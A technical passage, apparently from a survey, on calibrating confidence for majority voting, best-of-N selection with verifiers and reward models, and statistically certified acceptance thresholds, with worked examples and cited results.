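| PopQA | GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 37.6 | 27.2 | 26.1 |
| PopQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5% | 27.7 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
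| PopQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.8% | 45.9 | 31.3 | 30.7 |
| PopQA | Grok 4.20 | 40.9% | 43.1 | 31.3 | 30.2 |
| PopQA | Mistral Large | 38.9% | 47.2 | 48.0 | 47.4 |

The held-out share had a lower ECE than the same-sample share in all 15 rows, but only by 0.6 to 2.0 points, which left an ECE of 17 to 67 points. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's same-sample share averaged 83.5%, while its accuracy was 48.2%. Nearly all of that difference comes from wrong answers that the model gives repeatedly, including in fresh samples.

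When Wang and colleagues resampled the questions, the 95% interval for the improvement excluded zero in 11 of the 15 cases. The other four were on PopQA, where they resampled only 466 questions. Among questions with close contenders, the improvement was typically about 5 points, roughly as the formulas predict.

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE in three cases, by a large margin for Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA and PopQA and by a negligible one for Mistral Large on PopQA. Wang and colleagues treated answers with no stated confidence as 100% confident, which probably made stated confidence look worse in the other cases.

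Stated confidence can also rank answers better than agreement between samples does. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested models from two families on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three extra samples. But three samples measure agreement only very coarsely. Ding's comparison on 50 GPQA questions used far more samples, and agreement ranked answers slightly better than stated confidence, though the margin of error was wide.

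### What the difference between the estimates reveals

The average difference between the same-sample and held-out shares is about √(p/n) × φ(z), which is largest when two answers are tied. When the difference is large, repeating the vote could easily return another answer. Wang and colleagues propose using the difference to identify difficult questions, but it detects difficulty only when a model's answers vary. For Claude Opus 4.6 on PopQA, the two shares differed by 0.4 points on average, although about half of the returned answers were wrong.

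The difference between the winning answer's share of the voting samples and its share of the held-out samples is too noisy to interpret for a single question, but it is informative when averaged over a group of questions. With two equally likely answers and ten samples in each set, the expected difference is 12 percentage points, while the held-out share alone has a standard deviation of 16 points.

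### Dividing a sampling budget

An auditor who splits 50 saved votes into two sets of 25, using one to choose the answer and the other to count how often it appears, is testing a 25-vote rule, which picks the runner-up more often than the 50-vote rule does. To test a deployed 50-vote rule with held-out counting, the auditor needs 50 votes to choose the answer and further samples to count it. Averaging over random splits reduces the noise, but different splits may choose different answers, so the average may combine counts for different answers instead of measuring support for the one returned.

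With a fixed total, more votes for choosing make the winner more stable, and more votes for counting make its share more precise. At a true probability of 50%, the held-out share has a standard deviation of 10 points with 25 fresh samples. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote of K samples returns the model's most likely answer with a probability of at least

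1 − (A − 1) × exp(−K × γ² / 2)

where A is the number of possible answers and γ is the lead of the most likely one. For two answers with a lead of 20 points, the formula guarantees 95% reliability with 150 samples, though about 65 are enough in practice.

To measure average agreement across a whole task, adding questions helps far more than adding samples per question. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, show that n samples from one question give only as much information about this average as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent samples, where ρ is the correlation between samples from the same question. They estimated ρ at 0.48 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on AIME, a mathematics competition, so 50 samples from one question are about as informative as two from different questions. Once each question has enough samples for the vote, an auditor should therefore use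 any remaining samples on new questions. The formula also applies to systems that write the start of a solution once and continue it several times. The continuations may agree only because they share that start, so the samples used to measure agreement should each begin from the question itself.

Some systems save samples by stopping as soon as the votes agree. In Ding's simulation, this cut the average from 50 samples to about 20 without increasing the error rate. But stopping on agreement inflates the share further. If a system stops when its first three samples agree, and the model has two equally likely answers, the system will report a share of 100% a quarter of the time. *CITE* (2026) gives a test that stays valid under any stopping rule, but the test only certifies that an answer chosen in advance is the model's most likely one.

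### Errors in grouping answers

Grouping is easy when answers are numbers. A common method for open-ended answers puts two answers in the same group if a second model gives a probability above 50% that each implies the other. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) uses this method. Changing the 50% threshold changes the groups. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, notes that several groupings can be valid, depending on the level of detail.

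Suppose a model gives ten sampled answers for the cause of a patient's chest pain. Three are "heart attack", three are "myocardial infarction", the medical term for the same thing, and four are "pulmonary embolism". If the system groups the answers correctly, it returns "heart attack" with a 60% share. If it misses the synonym, it returns "pulmonary embolism" with 40%. If it merges all three terms, the merged answer has a 100% share. Held-out counting doesn't help, because the same grouping error affects both sets of votes.

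The way wrong answers are grouped also affects accuracy. In one experiment, *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) relabelled about half of the votes for the most popular wrong answer as votes for the least popular wrong answer, which raised the rate of correct results by 1.06 points.

An auditor should check by hand whether the two largest groups contain different answers, and repeat the analysis with a stricter and a looser threshold. The audit also needs a fixed rule for refusals. Matta and colleagues exclude them, so if six of 16 samples are refusals and eight of the other ten agree, the majority answer's share is 80% instead of 50%.

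### Turning agreement into confidence

Held-out counting corrects the estimate of agreement, but turning agreement into confidence still takes labelled questions. The size and direction of this adjustment vary between models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared vote shares with accuracy in more than 650 experiments, using 50 samples per question. Vote shares matched accuracy well for base models, which have only learned to predict text, when the models answered directly. This was true even of models with under a billion parameters.

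Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. If a model's most common answers each made up 70% of its samples but only 60% of them were right, moving some probability away from them would reduce its training error. They argue that training makes this correction if the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing. Their proofs cover only parts of the argument.

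Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, their winning answer was almost always correct, but its share of the votes was often much lower than its accuracy. Held-out counting would lower that share further, worsening the underconfidence.

The labelled questions must therefore be answered with the same model, prompt style and number of votes as the deployed system. In Ding's data, 52% is the right average confidence for GPT-4.1's GPQA answers with at least 80% agreement. But separating correct unanimous answers from wrong ones requires a different signal, such as a verifier's score, because any conversion of the vote share gives them all the same confidence.

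## Reranking with verifiers, reward models and the model's own confidence

A reranking system scores each candidate separately instead of counting matching answers. The score can come from a verifier, a reward model or the generator itself. These are trained to do different things, so their scores need different treatment before a system can report them as confidence.

### What each scorer learns to predict

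A verifier learns from candidates labelled right or wrong. Zhuang and colleagues' StartLux verifiers are language models that read a question with lettered options and derive their confidence from the probabilities they assign to the letters. Zhuang and colleagues trained them with cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest on average when the output equals the true probability. A verifier's score is therefore already an estimate of a probability, though it may be a bad one for candidates unlike the training data.

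A reward model usually learns from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the standard loss for a question x with a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r:

loss = −log σ(R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r))

Here R is the reward, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If two candidates have rewards of 3.1 and 2.4, the difference is 0.7 and σ(0.7) is about 0.67. The model therefore predicts a 67% chance that a rater would prefer the first candidate, but both candidates could be wrong.

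The generator learned to predict text, and later training usually favours responses that people like or that reach a correct answer. Its token probabilities measure how likely the model is to produce a text, so they are only indirect evidence that the text is correct.

### Turning a reward into a probability

The training loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 2 to the reward of every candidate for one question and subtracting 5 from the reward of every candidate for another would leave the loss unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary and can differ from question to question.

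Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had to set a common zero point before they could compare reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They shifted each model's scores so that the generator's ordinary outputs averaged zero, then rescaled the scores on a validation set. Neither step changes which candidate scores highest.

To get a confidence, a developer needs outputs with labels of right or wrong. A common choice is to fit

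confidence = σ(a × reward + b)

Suppose the fit gives a = 1.5 and b = −3. A reward of 3.1 becomes a confidence of 84%, and a reward of 2.4 becomes 65%. But if the rewards for another question are all 2 points higher, a candidate of the same quality as the first scores 5.1 and gets a confidence of 99%. To check for this, a developer can group questions by the average reward of their candidates and compare confidence with accuracy in each group.

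As in the audit, the labelled outputs should be ones the rule returned at the deployed N. This applies even to a verifier whose scores are already probabilities.

### How far selection shifts a verifier's confidence

Zhuang and colleagues ran best-of-N with nine verifiers: three of their own, two decision models from other developers and four chat models. The candidates were answers to new variants of GSM8K training problems, to problems from five unseen arithmetic datasets and to reasoning tasks.

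When the 9-billion-parameter verifier discussed in the first section assigned 80–90% confidence, 92% of individual responses were correct, compared with 78% of best-of-32 winners. The verifier was therefore underconfident on individual responses and overconfident on selected ones, by about 7 points in each case if its mean confidence was near 85%.

The main finding is that, at the same reported confidence, accuracy is 14 points lower for selected responses than for individual ones. The verifier might seem nearly calibrated to someone who tested only selected responses. Someone who tested only individual responses would see underconfidence and raise the confidence in this band to 92%. That wouldn't change which responses are selected, so 78% of the selected responses would still be correct, and the verifier would be overconfident about them by 14 points.

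In their wider comparison, Zhuang and colleagues avoided this complication by first calibrating each verifier on individual responses. At N = 16, 111 of 113 pairs of generator and verifier were still overconfident. The gap grew with N in all 126 runs, as shared difficulty predicts, but its size varied widely. On the unseen datasets, tested with five verifiers and N from 2 to 32, it ranged from 0.8 to 14.6 points. The shift also undermines acceptance thresholds set on individual responses.

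These are a developer's own results, from a preprint that also proposes a correction for the problem. The 113 pairs share verifiers and problems, so they amount to far fewer than 113 independent tests. Still, the pattern has only two exceptions, which makes it hard to attribute to a peculiarity of the StartLux models.

### Inflated confidence and worsening choices

Selection can improve the output and still leave the winner overconfident. In the easy-and-hard example, going from one candidate to 16 raised accuracy but also made confidence exceed accuracy, so a user who ignored the confidence would be better off with 16 candidates.

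If accuracy falls as the number of candidates N grows, the scorer is picking worse outputs, and adjusting the confidence afterwards can't change which ones it picked.

If quality falls while the score rises, either the noise has an unusual distribution, such as one with rare but enormous errors, or the scorer makes consistent mistakes. Ordinary noise doesn't cause this. In the earlier example with 16 noisy scores, the winner was still better on average than a random candidate. Gao and colleagues prove that when quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, a higher score always means higher expected quality, however large the noise is. The limit on useful candidates that Dalal and colleagues derived for beam search comes from a different model, in which only one candidate is correct however many the search adds.

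Extending the earlier invented example, in which 1% of candidates contain a hidden mistake and always get the highest score, shows how choices get worse. Suppose half of the candidates are correct and 49% contain ordinary mistakes. The verifier gives zero confidence to candidates with ordinary mistakes and about 98% to the rest, with those containing the hidden mistake scoring slightly higher than the correct ones. It is calibrated on individual candidates, because 50 of every 51 that get about 98% confidence are correct.

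| Candidates | Accuracy of returned output | Mean confidence | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 6 | 92.8% | 96.7% | +3.9 points |
| 32 | 72.5% | 98.0% | +25.5 points |
| 100 | 36.6% | 98.0% | +61.4 points |

Up to six candidates, each new one mainly raises the chance that at least one is correct. Beyond that, nearly every question already has a correct candidate, so adding more mostly gives the hidden mistake more chances to appear and be selected. An audit at N = 6 would find a large gain in accuracy and a small gap, but it would not show what happens at N = 32.

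### Reward overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues published the classic measurement of such a rise and fall in 2022, and called it overoptimisation. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then picked outputs with the smaller models and scored the selected outputs with the gold model.

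As N grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own score for the winners kept rising. The gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(log N − (N − 1) / N)

The distance d measures how far selection moves the outputs from what the generator would normally produce, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to N = 60,000.

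Because d grows very slowly with N, the gold score declines much more gradually than in the hidden-mistake example. If it peaked at N = 32, it would not fall back to its starting level until about N = 59,000. For the N that most systems use, the formula suggests that extra candidates past the peak waste computing power more than they damage the output. A scorer with a different kind of error may not follow this formula.

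Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, and overoptimisation was about the same, with almost the same gap between the reward model's score and the gold score. A developer therefore can't rely on a larger generator to make up for a weak reward model.

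The experiment used models from the GPT-3 generation, and its gold standard was another model's quality scores. It shows that the curve can turn downwards, but not where it turns for a current verifier that checks answers to maths problems.

### Accuracy curves on maths problems

Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, measured such curves with exact labels, using two small models (Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-4B) and up to 32 candidates per GSM8K problem. Balaji built five scorers for each model, all fitted on separate problems to predict whether a solution reaches the right answer. They differ in what they take as input:

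- The confidence scorer uses summary statistics of the solution's token probabilities.
- The probe uses the generator's internal activations directly.
- The logit lens and the J-lens translate those activations into words at each reasoning step and track how the words change.
- The surface scorer uses the meaning of the written steps, in the form of sentence embeddings.

For several scorers, accuracy peaked with a small number of candidates and then fell as more were added. On Qwen3-4B, the probe's accuracy peaked at two candidates and was 3.3 points lower at 32, while the confidence scorer's peaked at four and then fell 1.8 points. On Qwen3.5-4B, the surface scorer lost 5.7 points and the logit lens lost 2.6. The exception was the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, which kept improving and gained 7.7 points. An appendix table lists this gain as only 3.8 points, but the larger figure fits the paper's other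 results, in which selection cut the error rate from 20% to 12%.

Most of these changes are small in absolute terms. The curves are based on 149 problems for Qwen3.5-4B and 243 for Qwen3-4B, so the losses of 5.7 and 3.3 points each correspond to about eight problems. Balaji notes the wide margins of error and makes no firm claim about which scorer is best. The curves are reasonable evidence that more candidates don't always help, but they don't reliably show the N at which a given scorer peaks.

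The two probes differed less in AUROC than their curves would suggest. On individual solutions to test problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.71 for Qwen3-4B. Both ranked solutions well above chance, but selection helped one model and eventually hurt the other. One possible reason is that AUROC mostly compares solutions to different problems. A scorer can get a high AUROC by recognising hard problems, but that doesn't help it choose between two solutions to the same problem.

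### Scores from the generator itself

Using the generator's own confidence to rank its candidates saves the cost of a second model. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, propose a score that measures how far the model's token probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary:

self-certainty = −(1 / nV) × Σ_i Σ_j log(V × p_ij)

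Here n is the number of tokens in the candidate, V is the size of the vocabulary, and p_ij is the probability of vocabulary item j at position i. When probability is spread evenly over the vocabulary, every p_ij is 1/V and the score is zero. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The score has no upper limit, so it needs a fitted conversion before it can serve as a confidence.

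Unlike sequence probability, self-certainty at a given step doesn't depend on which token the model drew. A solution that took one of the 0.1 options gets the same 0.43 for that step as one that took the 0.7 option. An unlucky draw affects the score only through the steps that follow. Kang and colleagues explain that an early mistake makes the model less certain in later steps, even when the calculations in those steps are flawless, so an average over the whole solution can reveal the mistake.

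In their experiments, self-certainty separated correct from incorrect samples better than the other confidence measures they tried and gave the best accuracy at larger N. They report that it improves with N much as reward models do, and that it works on open-ended tasks where majority voting can't count matching answers. But self-certainty measures only how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 often gave the same wrong answer in nearly every sample, and self-certainty would probably be high for many of those answers.

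A generator can also rate a candidate by answering a question about it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that the rating depends on who seems to have written the answer. They showed six open-weight models identical answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, once in the model's own turn of the conversation and once in the user's message.

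| How the model gave its confidence | Average increase when the answer appeared as its own | Average increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is correct | 15.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 26.1 points |

The effect varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for the larger Llama model and 35.4 points for the larger Qwen model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. This requires no retraining.

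The experiments didn't test best-of-N, and the models rated all four options of every question, including many that they would never have chosen. If the increase in confidence is the same for all of a model's candidates, the winner doesn't change and only the reported confidence is too high. The choice could change when a system pools candidates from several models and one of those models does the scoring. If that model's candidates are presented to it as its own and the others as a user's, its candidates have an unfair advantage.

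### Reward models that favour confident wording

Reward models can inflate confidence by favouring candidates that state high confidence. Leng and colleagues tested this on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. They added a line to each response with a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3), and recorded which version got the higher reward. The models tested included ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a chat model whose preference training lets it serve as one.

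| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Better response beats worse one, no confidence added | 92% | 75% |
| High confidence beats low, same better response | 97% | 60% |
| High confidence beats low, same worse response | 87% | 59% |
| Better response with low confidence beats worse one with high | 41% | 64% |

A single line of text containing random numbers, and therefore no information about quality, reversed most of ArmoRM's correct choices. Tulu had a much weaker form of the same bias, so an auditor can't assume that one reward model's result applies to another.

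The bias toward confident answers can lower accuracy in best-of-N selection, because a confidently worded wrong answer can beat a cautious right one. Among candidates of equal quality, the one that states the highest confidence will also tend to win. If the system passes that stated confidence on to the user, the user sees a number that was selected for being high.

Leng and colleagues reduced the bias by training reward models further on the same kind of pairs, so that the models favour high stated confidence on better responses and low stated confidence on worse ones. They then used these reward models to train the generator with reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, this cut the ECE of a Llama model's stated confidence by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with the standard method.

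### Can a noiseless verifier harm calibration?

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, claim that best-of-N harms calibration even when the verifier is noiseless. They study systems that report a confidence for a proposed action and may go ahead without human approval only if that confidence reaches a threshold. The proof makes these assumptions:

- All the candidates for a task have the same true chance of success, which is below the threshold.
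- At least some candidates report a confidence above the threshold.
- No two candidates get exactly the same score from the verifier.
- Among candidates above the threshold, one that reports a higher confidence never gets a lower score.

Under these assumptions, best-of-N never reduces the mean squared difference between reported confidence and the true chance of success among outputs that reach the threshold, compared with a single candidate. If the score also rises strictly with reported confidence for all candidates, which is what Lovén and colleagues mean by a noiseless verifier, this mean never shrinks as N grows. It approaches the squared difference at the highest confidence the generator ever reports.

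Suppose the true chance of success is 60%, the threshold is 80%, and reported confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. A single output that reaches the threshold reports 90% on average, which is 30 points too high. If the rule picks the most confident of 16 candidates, the average is about 97%, or 37 points too high, and the gap approaches 40 points as the number of candidates grows. Most of the overconfidence is present with one candidate, because any output that reaches the 80% threshold overstates its 60% chance of success.

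In the proof, "noiseless" means that the verifier follows the reported confidence exactly, not that it has any information about correctness. Even a better verifier could not find a better candidate, since every candidate has the same chance of success. The result is therefore consistent with the earlier proof that selecting on an exact posterior mean causes no overconfidence. Lovén and colleagues point out that without the last assumption the difference can shrink.

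How much the claim matters in practice depends on how closely real scorers follow reported confidence. In tests by Leng and colleagues, ArmoRM followed it fairly closely, favouring the higher confidence in 97% and 87% of otherwise identical pairs. Tulu followed it much less closely, at about 60%. Most candidates for a real question also differ in their chance of being correct, so a good verifier can select those more likely to be correct.

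### Testing a reranker

Instead of drawing random subsets of the saved candidates, as in the general audit, an auditor can average over all possible subsets with a formula. If each question has M saved candidates, ranked by score from 1 (the highest) to M, the candidate at rank k wins a random set of n with probability

C(M − k, n − 1) / C(M, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 32 saved candidates and n = 4, the top candidate wins 12.5% of the time and the next one 11.3%. Averaging the candidates' correctness with these weights gives the expected accuracy of best-of-4, and averaging their confidence gives its mean confidence. Balaji used weights of this kind for the accuracy curves. Plotting both averages against n distinguishes the two problems: a widening gap with rising accuracy calls for better calibration, and falling accuracy calls for fewer candidates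 or a different scorer.

An auditor can test for a bias towards confident wording by rewriting candidates to sound more or less certain without changing their content, scoring them again and counting how often the winner changes. If the generator scores its own candidates, the auditor can present them as the user's and make the same comparison.

Consistent mistakes are harder to find because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Comparing the wrong winners with all the wrong candidates can help. The hidden mistake in the example accounts for only 2% of wrong candidates but practically all the wrong winners at N = 32. Sorting a hundred wrong outputs from each group by type of mistake would reveal a difference of that size.

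## Setting an acceptance threshold with an error guarantee

An audit estimates how often returned outputs are wrong at each level of confidence. An operator who wants to release some outputs without review needs something stronger: a confidence threshold with a limit on the error rate above it. That threshold has to come from a finite set of labelled outputs, and a lucky sample can make a bad threshold look good. The operator therefore sets two numbers, the highest acceptable selective error, α, and the highest acceptable chance of being misled by the sample, δ. The guarantee is

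P(selective error at the chosen threshold ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability covers the random draw of the labelled outputs, known as the calibration set. A threshold that passes a test of this kind has a certificate. If no threshold passes, the system accepts nothing.

A target error rate is only worth certifying if it is below the rule's overall error rate. A rule that is wrong 4% of the time meets a 5% target by accepting every output.

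### Testing a single threshold

Suppose an operator fixes a threshold of 90% in advance, with α and δ both at 5%. Of 500 labelled outputs that the rule returned, 200 have a confidence of at least 90%, and four of those are wrong. The observed error rate is 2%. The exact binomial test gives the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were 5%:

P(Binomial(200, 0.05) ≤ 4) = 2.6%

This is below δ, so the threshold passes. A higher true error rate would make four or fewer errors even less likely, so the test also covers every rate above 5%. With five errors, the chance of seeing that few would be 6.2% and the threshold would fail, although the observed error rate would be only 2.5%.

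The Clopper–Pearson limit reverses the same calculation to find the error rate at which the chance of four or fewer errors is exactly 5%. Here that rate is about 4.5%. The threshold passes when this limit is no higher than the target. The calculation assumes that the outputs are independent draws from the intended use, so each problem should contribute only one output.

The limit is also useful for reading papers that report only observed rates. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) proposes a system in which one language model defends an answer while another challenges it, and the system reports the answers that survive unrevised. With two Claude models, the system reported answers to 77% of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, and 84.2% of those answers were right. That is about 24 errors in 152 accepted answers, an observed error rate of 16%. The 95% limit is about 21.5%, and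 it holds only if nobody tuned the system on the same questions.

### The smallest number of labels that can support a claim

The best possible result is a set of accepted outputs with no errors. If the true error rate were α, the chance of m correct outputs in a row would be (1 − α)^m. For this to be no more than δ, m must be at least

log δ / log(1 − α)

With α and δ at 5%, this is 58.4. If the true error rate were 5%, a run of 58 outputs would have a 5.1% chance of being error-free, and a run of 59 would have a 4.8% chance. An operator therefore needs at least 59 accepted outputs to certify 5% error at 95% assurance, even if none contains an error. The minimum rises to 93 with one error, 124 with two and 181 with four.

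An operator who tests several thresholds and uses the best gives chance several opportunities. The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ equally among the thresholds. With 20 thresholds, a target of 10% and a δ of 10%, each test has an allowance of 0.5%, and the minimum is

log 0.005 / log 0.9 = 50.3

or 51 error-free outputs. A single threshold fixed in advance would need only 22.

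### Fixed-sequence testing

The operator can avoid dividing δ by testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, apply this method, called fixed-sequence testing, to machine learning models. The steps are:

1. List the thresholds and their order without looking at the calibration set. The usual order runs from strict to permissive.
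2. Apply the exact test to the first threshold, using the whole of δ.
3. If it passes, test the next one, again using the whole of δ.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

The table continues the invented example of 500 returned outputs.

| Threshold | Accepted outputs | Errors | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 1 | 1.6% | Pass |
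| 90% | 200 | 4 | 2.6% | Pass |
| 85% | 260 | 6 | 2.3% | Pass |
| 80% | 310 | 11 | 14.7% | Fail |
| 75% | 390 | 11 | 2.5% | Not tested |

The operator accepts outputs with a confidence of at least 85%, which gives a coverage of 52%. The 75% threshold would have passed if tested alone, but the sequence of tests had already stopped. With the Bonferroni correction, each of the five thresholds would need a chance of 1% or less to pass, and none would.

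Every test can use the whole of δ because the procedure stops at the first threshold that fails. It can certify a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target only if the first such threshold in the order passes, which has probability at most δ. This holds even if the error rate doesn't rise steadily as the threshold falls, which matters when a verifier gives its highest scores to mistakes it can't detect.

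If the first threshold is too strict, the test can stop before any threshold passes. For example, a 99% confidence threshold that only 40 outputs meet can't pass even if all 40 are correct. Balaji therefore starts at a threshold expected to accept more than the minimum number of outputs, and uses separate training data to fix both the thresholds and the starting point. Across 21 combinations of model and scorer, with a target of three quarters of each model's overall error rate, this raised mean coverage to 16%, from 5% with a Bonferroni correction.

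### Guarantees that hold only on average

Some methods guarantee only that selective error is at most α on average over possible calibration sets. If half of all calibration sets led to thresholds with 2% error and half to thresholds with 8%, at equal coverage, a 5% guarantee of this kind would hold even though half of the operators would have an 8% error rate.

Even this weaker guarantee can fail if the threshold is chosen carelessly. *LEC* (2025) chooses the loosest threshold at which the number of errors plus one is no more than α times the number of accepted outputs. For 200 accepted outputs and a 5% target, that allows nine errors, where the exact test allows four. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which this rule's error rate exceeds the target even on average.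 As the threshold is loosened, each additional correct output makes the condition easier to meet and each wrong one makes it harder, so a looser threshold can pass after a stricter one fails. Choosing the loosest threshold that passes therefore favours those that pass because of a lucky run of correct outputs.

Their remedy starts from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe and searches only slightly beyond it. Suppose the starting threshold accepts 40% of outputs with an error rate of 2.5%, the target is 5%, and the calibration set has about 1,000 outputs. Under their less cautious formula, the search can then include only seven more calibration outputs.

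The method with the stronger guarantee is older. Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) combined an exact binomial limit with a binary search over thresholds, and much of the later work builds on it.

### Why selected outputs need their own certificate

All of these methods assume that the calibration outputs resemble the outputs the system will accept later. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, high-scoring candidates are wrong 17% of the time when the system draws only one. An operator who labelled 1,000 of them and found 170 errors could certify an error rate of at most 20% with 95% assurance. That limit would apply only to single candidates. If the system then returned the best of 16, 34.6% of the accepted outputs would be wrong.

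Zhuang and colleagues measured this effect with fixed-sequence tests at 95% assurance. They split the source problems in half 20 times, each time certifying thresholds on one half and measuring errors on the other. For best-of-16 selection with a 5% error target, thresholds certified on individual responses led to error rates above the target in 44 of 67 generator-verifier pairs, while thresholds certified on selected responses did so in none.

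Larger candidate pools increased the excess. The table gives error rates among accepted responses for the three StartLux verifiers, again with a 5% target. In the best-of-256 test, the candidates came from a generator with 0.8 billion parameters.

| Verifier | Best-of-32, individual thresholds | Best-of-256, individual thresholds | Best-of-256, thresholds from selected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
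| 4B | 10.1% | 12.9% | 3.4% |
| 9B | 9.3% | 11.6% | 3.3% |
| 27B | 7.6% | 7.8% | 3.7% |

For best-of-32, certifying on selected responses brought the error rates down to between 3.5% and 4.3%. The measured rate still exceeded 5% in up to four of the 20 splits, depending on the verifier. A procedure with 95% assurance should fail in at most about one calibration in 20, but these counts don't show that it failed more often, because each measurement has sampling error and the splits reuse the same problems.

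Certifying a system's overall error rate can also hide a part of the system that is often wrong. Suppose 95% of accepted answers come directly from a model and are wrong 4% of the time, while the other 5% go through a slower reasoning step and are wrong 24% of the time. The overall error rate is 5%. Zhuang and colleagues found an extreme case in a set of difficult decisions in Chinese, using a 4-billion-parameter model that answered directly when it was confident and reasoned first when it wasn't. With conventional thresholds and a 5% target, about 27% of the accepted answers from the reasoning step were wrong. When they certified each route separately, the system accepted no answers from that step, and its overall error rate was 4.6%.

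### Matching the calibration set to the selection

*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) gives a general explanation of why calibration on selected outputs works. It studies conformal prediction, which replaces a single prediction with a set of outcomes that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability.

Suppose there are 99 calibration examples, each with a misfit score that measures how badly the true outcome fitted the model's prediction. If a new example comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. A 90% prediction set includes every outcome whose score would be no larger than that threshold.

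The argument requires exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the 100 examples is equally likely. Picking the new example because its prediction looks promising breaks this assumption. Jin and Ren cite an analysis of drug-discovery data in which more than 30% of the promising-looking prediction sets missed the true outcome, although the nominal miss rate was 1%.

Jin and Ren compare a selected example only with calibration examples that could have taken its place. For each calibration example, they swap it with the selected example and run the selection again. If the rule selects the calibration example in its new position, they add that example to the reference set. They prove that prediction sets built from the reference set have the target coverage among selected examples. The proof applies to any selection rule that doesn't depend on the order of the calibration examples.

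Suppose a company sends a customer the ten highest-scoring of 200 outputs. A calibration output can be swapped in for one of the ten if it scores above the 11th-highest of the 200, so the reference set is every calibration output above that score. In best-of-N, the rule compares only the candidates for one question, so the right reference set is the winners on the calibration questions, produced with the same N.

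This guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, like the guarantees two subsections earlier, and it depends on having enough reference examples. With fewer than 19, a 95% prediction set has to include every possible outcome.

### The cost in coverage

A threshold can easily avoid errors by accepting almost nothing, so a certified system's error rate means little without its coverage. Balaji measured both using small calibration sets, which represent tasks where an expert has to grade every solution. The main experiment used seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters, and between 67 and 158 calibration problems from GSM8K for each. Balaji repeated each calibration 1,000 times on different splits, with a δ of 10% shared across up to 20 thresholds.

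Under these conditions, a 5% target requires at least 104 error-free accepted solutions. Four of the seven calibration sets each contained fewer than 104 solutions, and every scorer's mean coverage was below 0.1%.

For best-of-32, Balaji used two of the models and set each one's target error rate to its overall error rate in the main experiment, 16% for Qwen3.5-4B and 10% for Qwen3-4B. One test certified thresholds on single solutions and applied them to selected solutions. Another certified thresholds on selected solutions. The table shows the confidence scorer and the probe, the two scorers that produced certificates often enough to compare.

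| Model and scorer | Error ÷ target, single solutions | Error ÷ target, best-of-32 | Coverage, certified and used on single solutions | Coverage, certified and used on best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 0.92 | 1.25 | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 0.70 | 0.69 | 8.7% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 0.78 | 1.12 | 5.4% | 0.5% |
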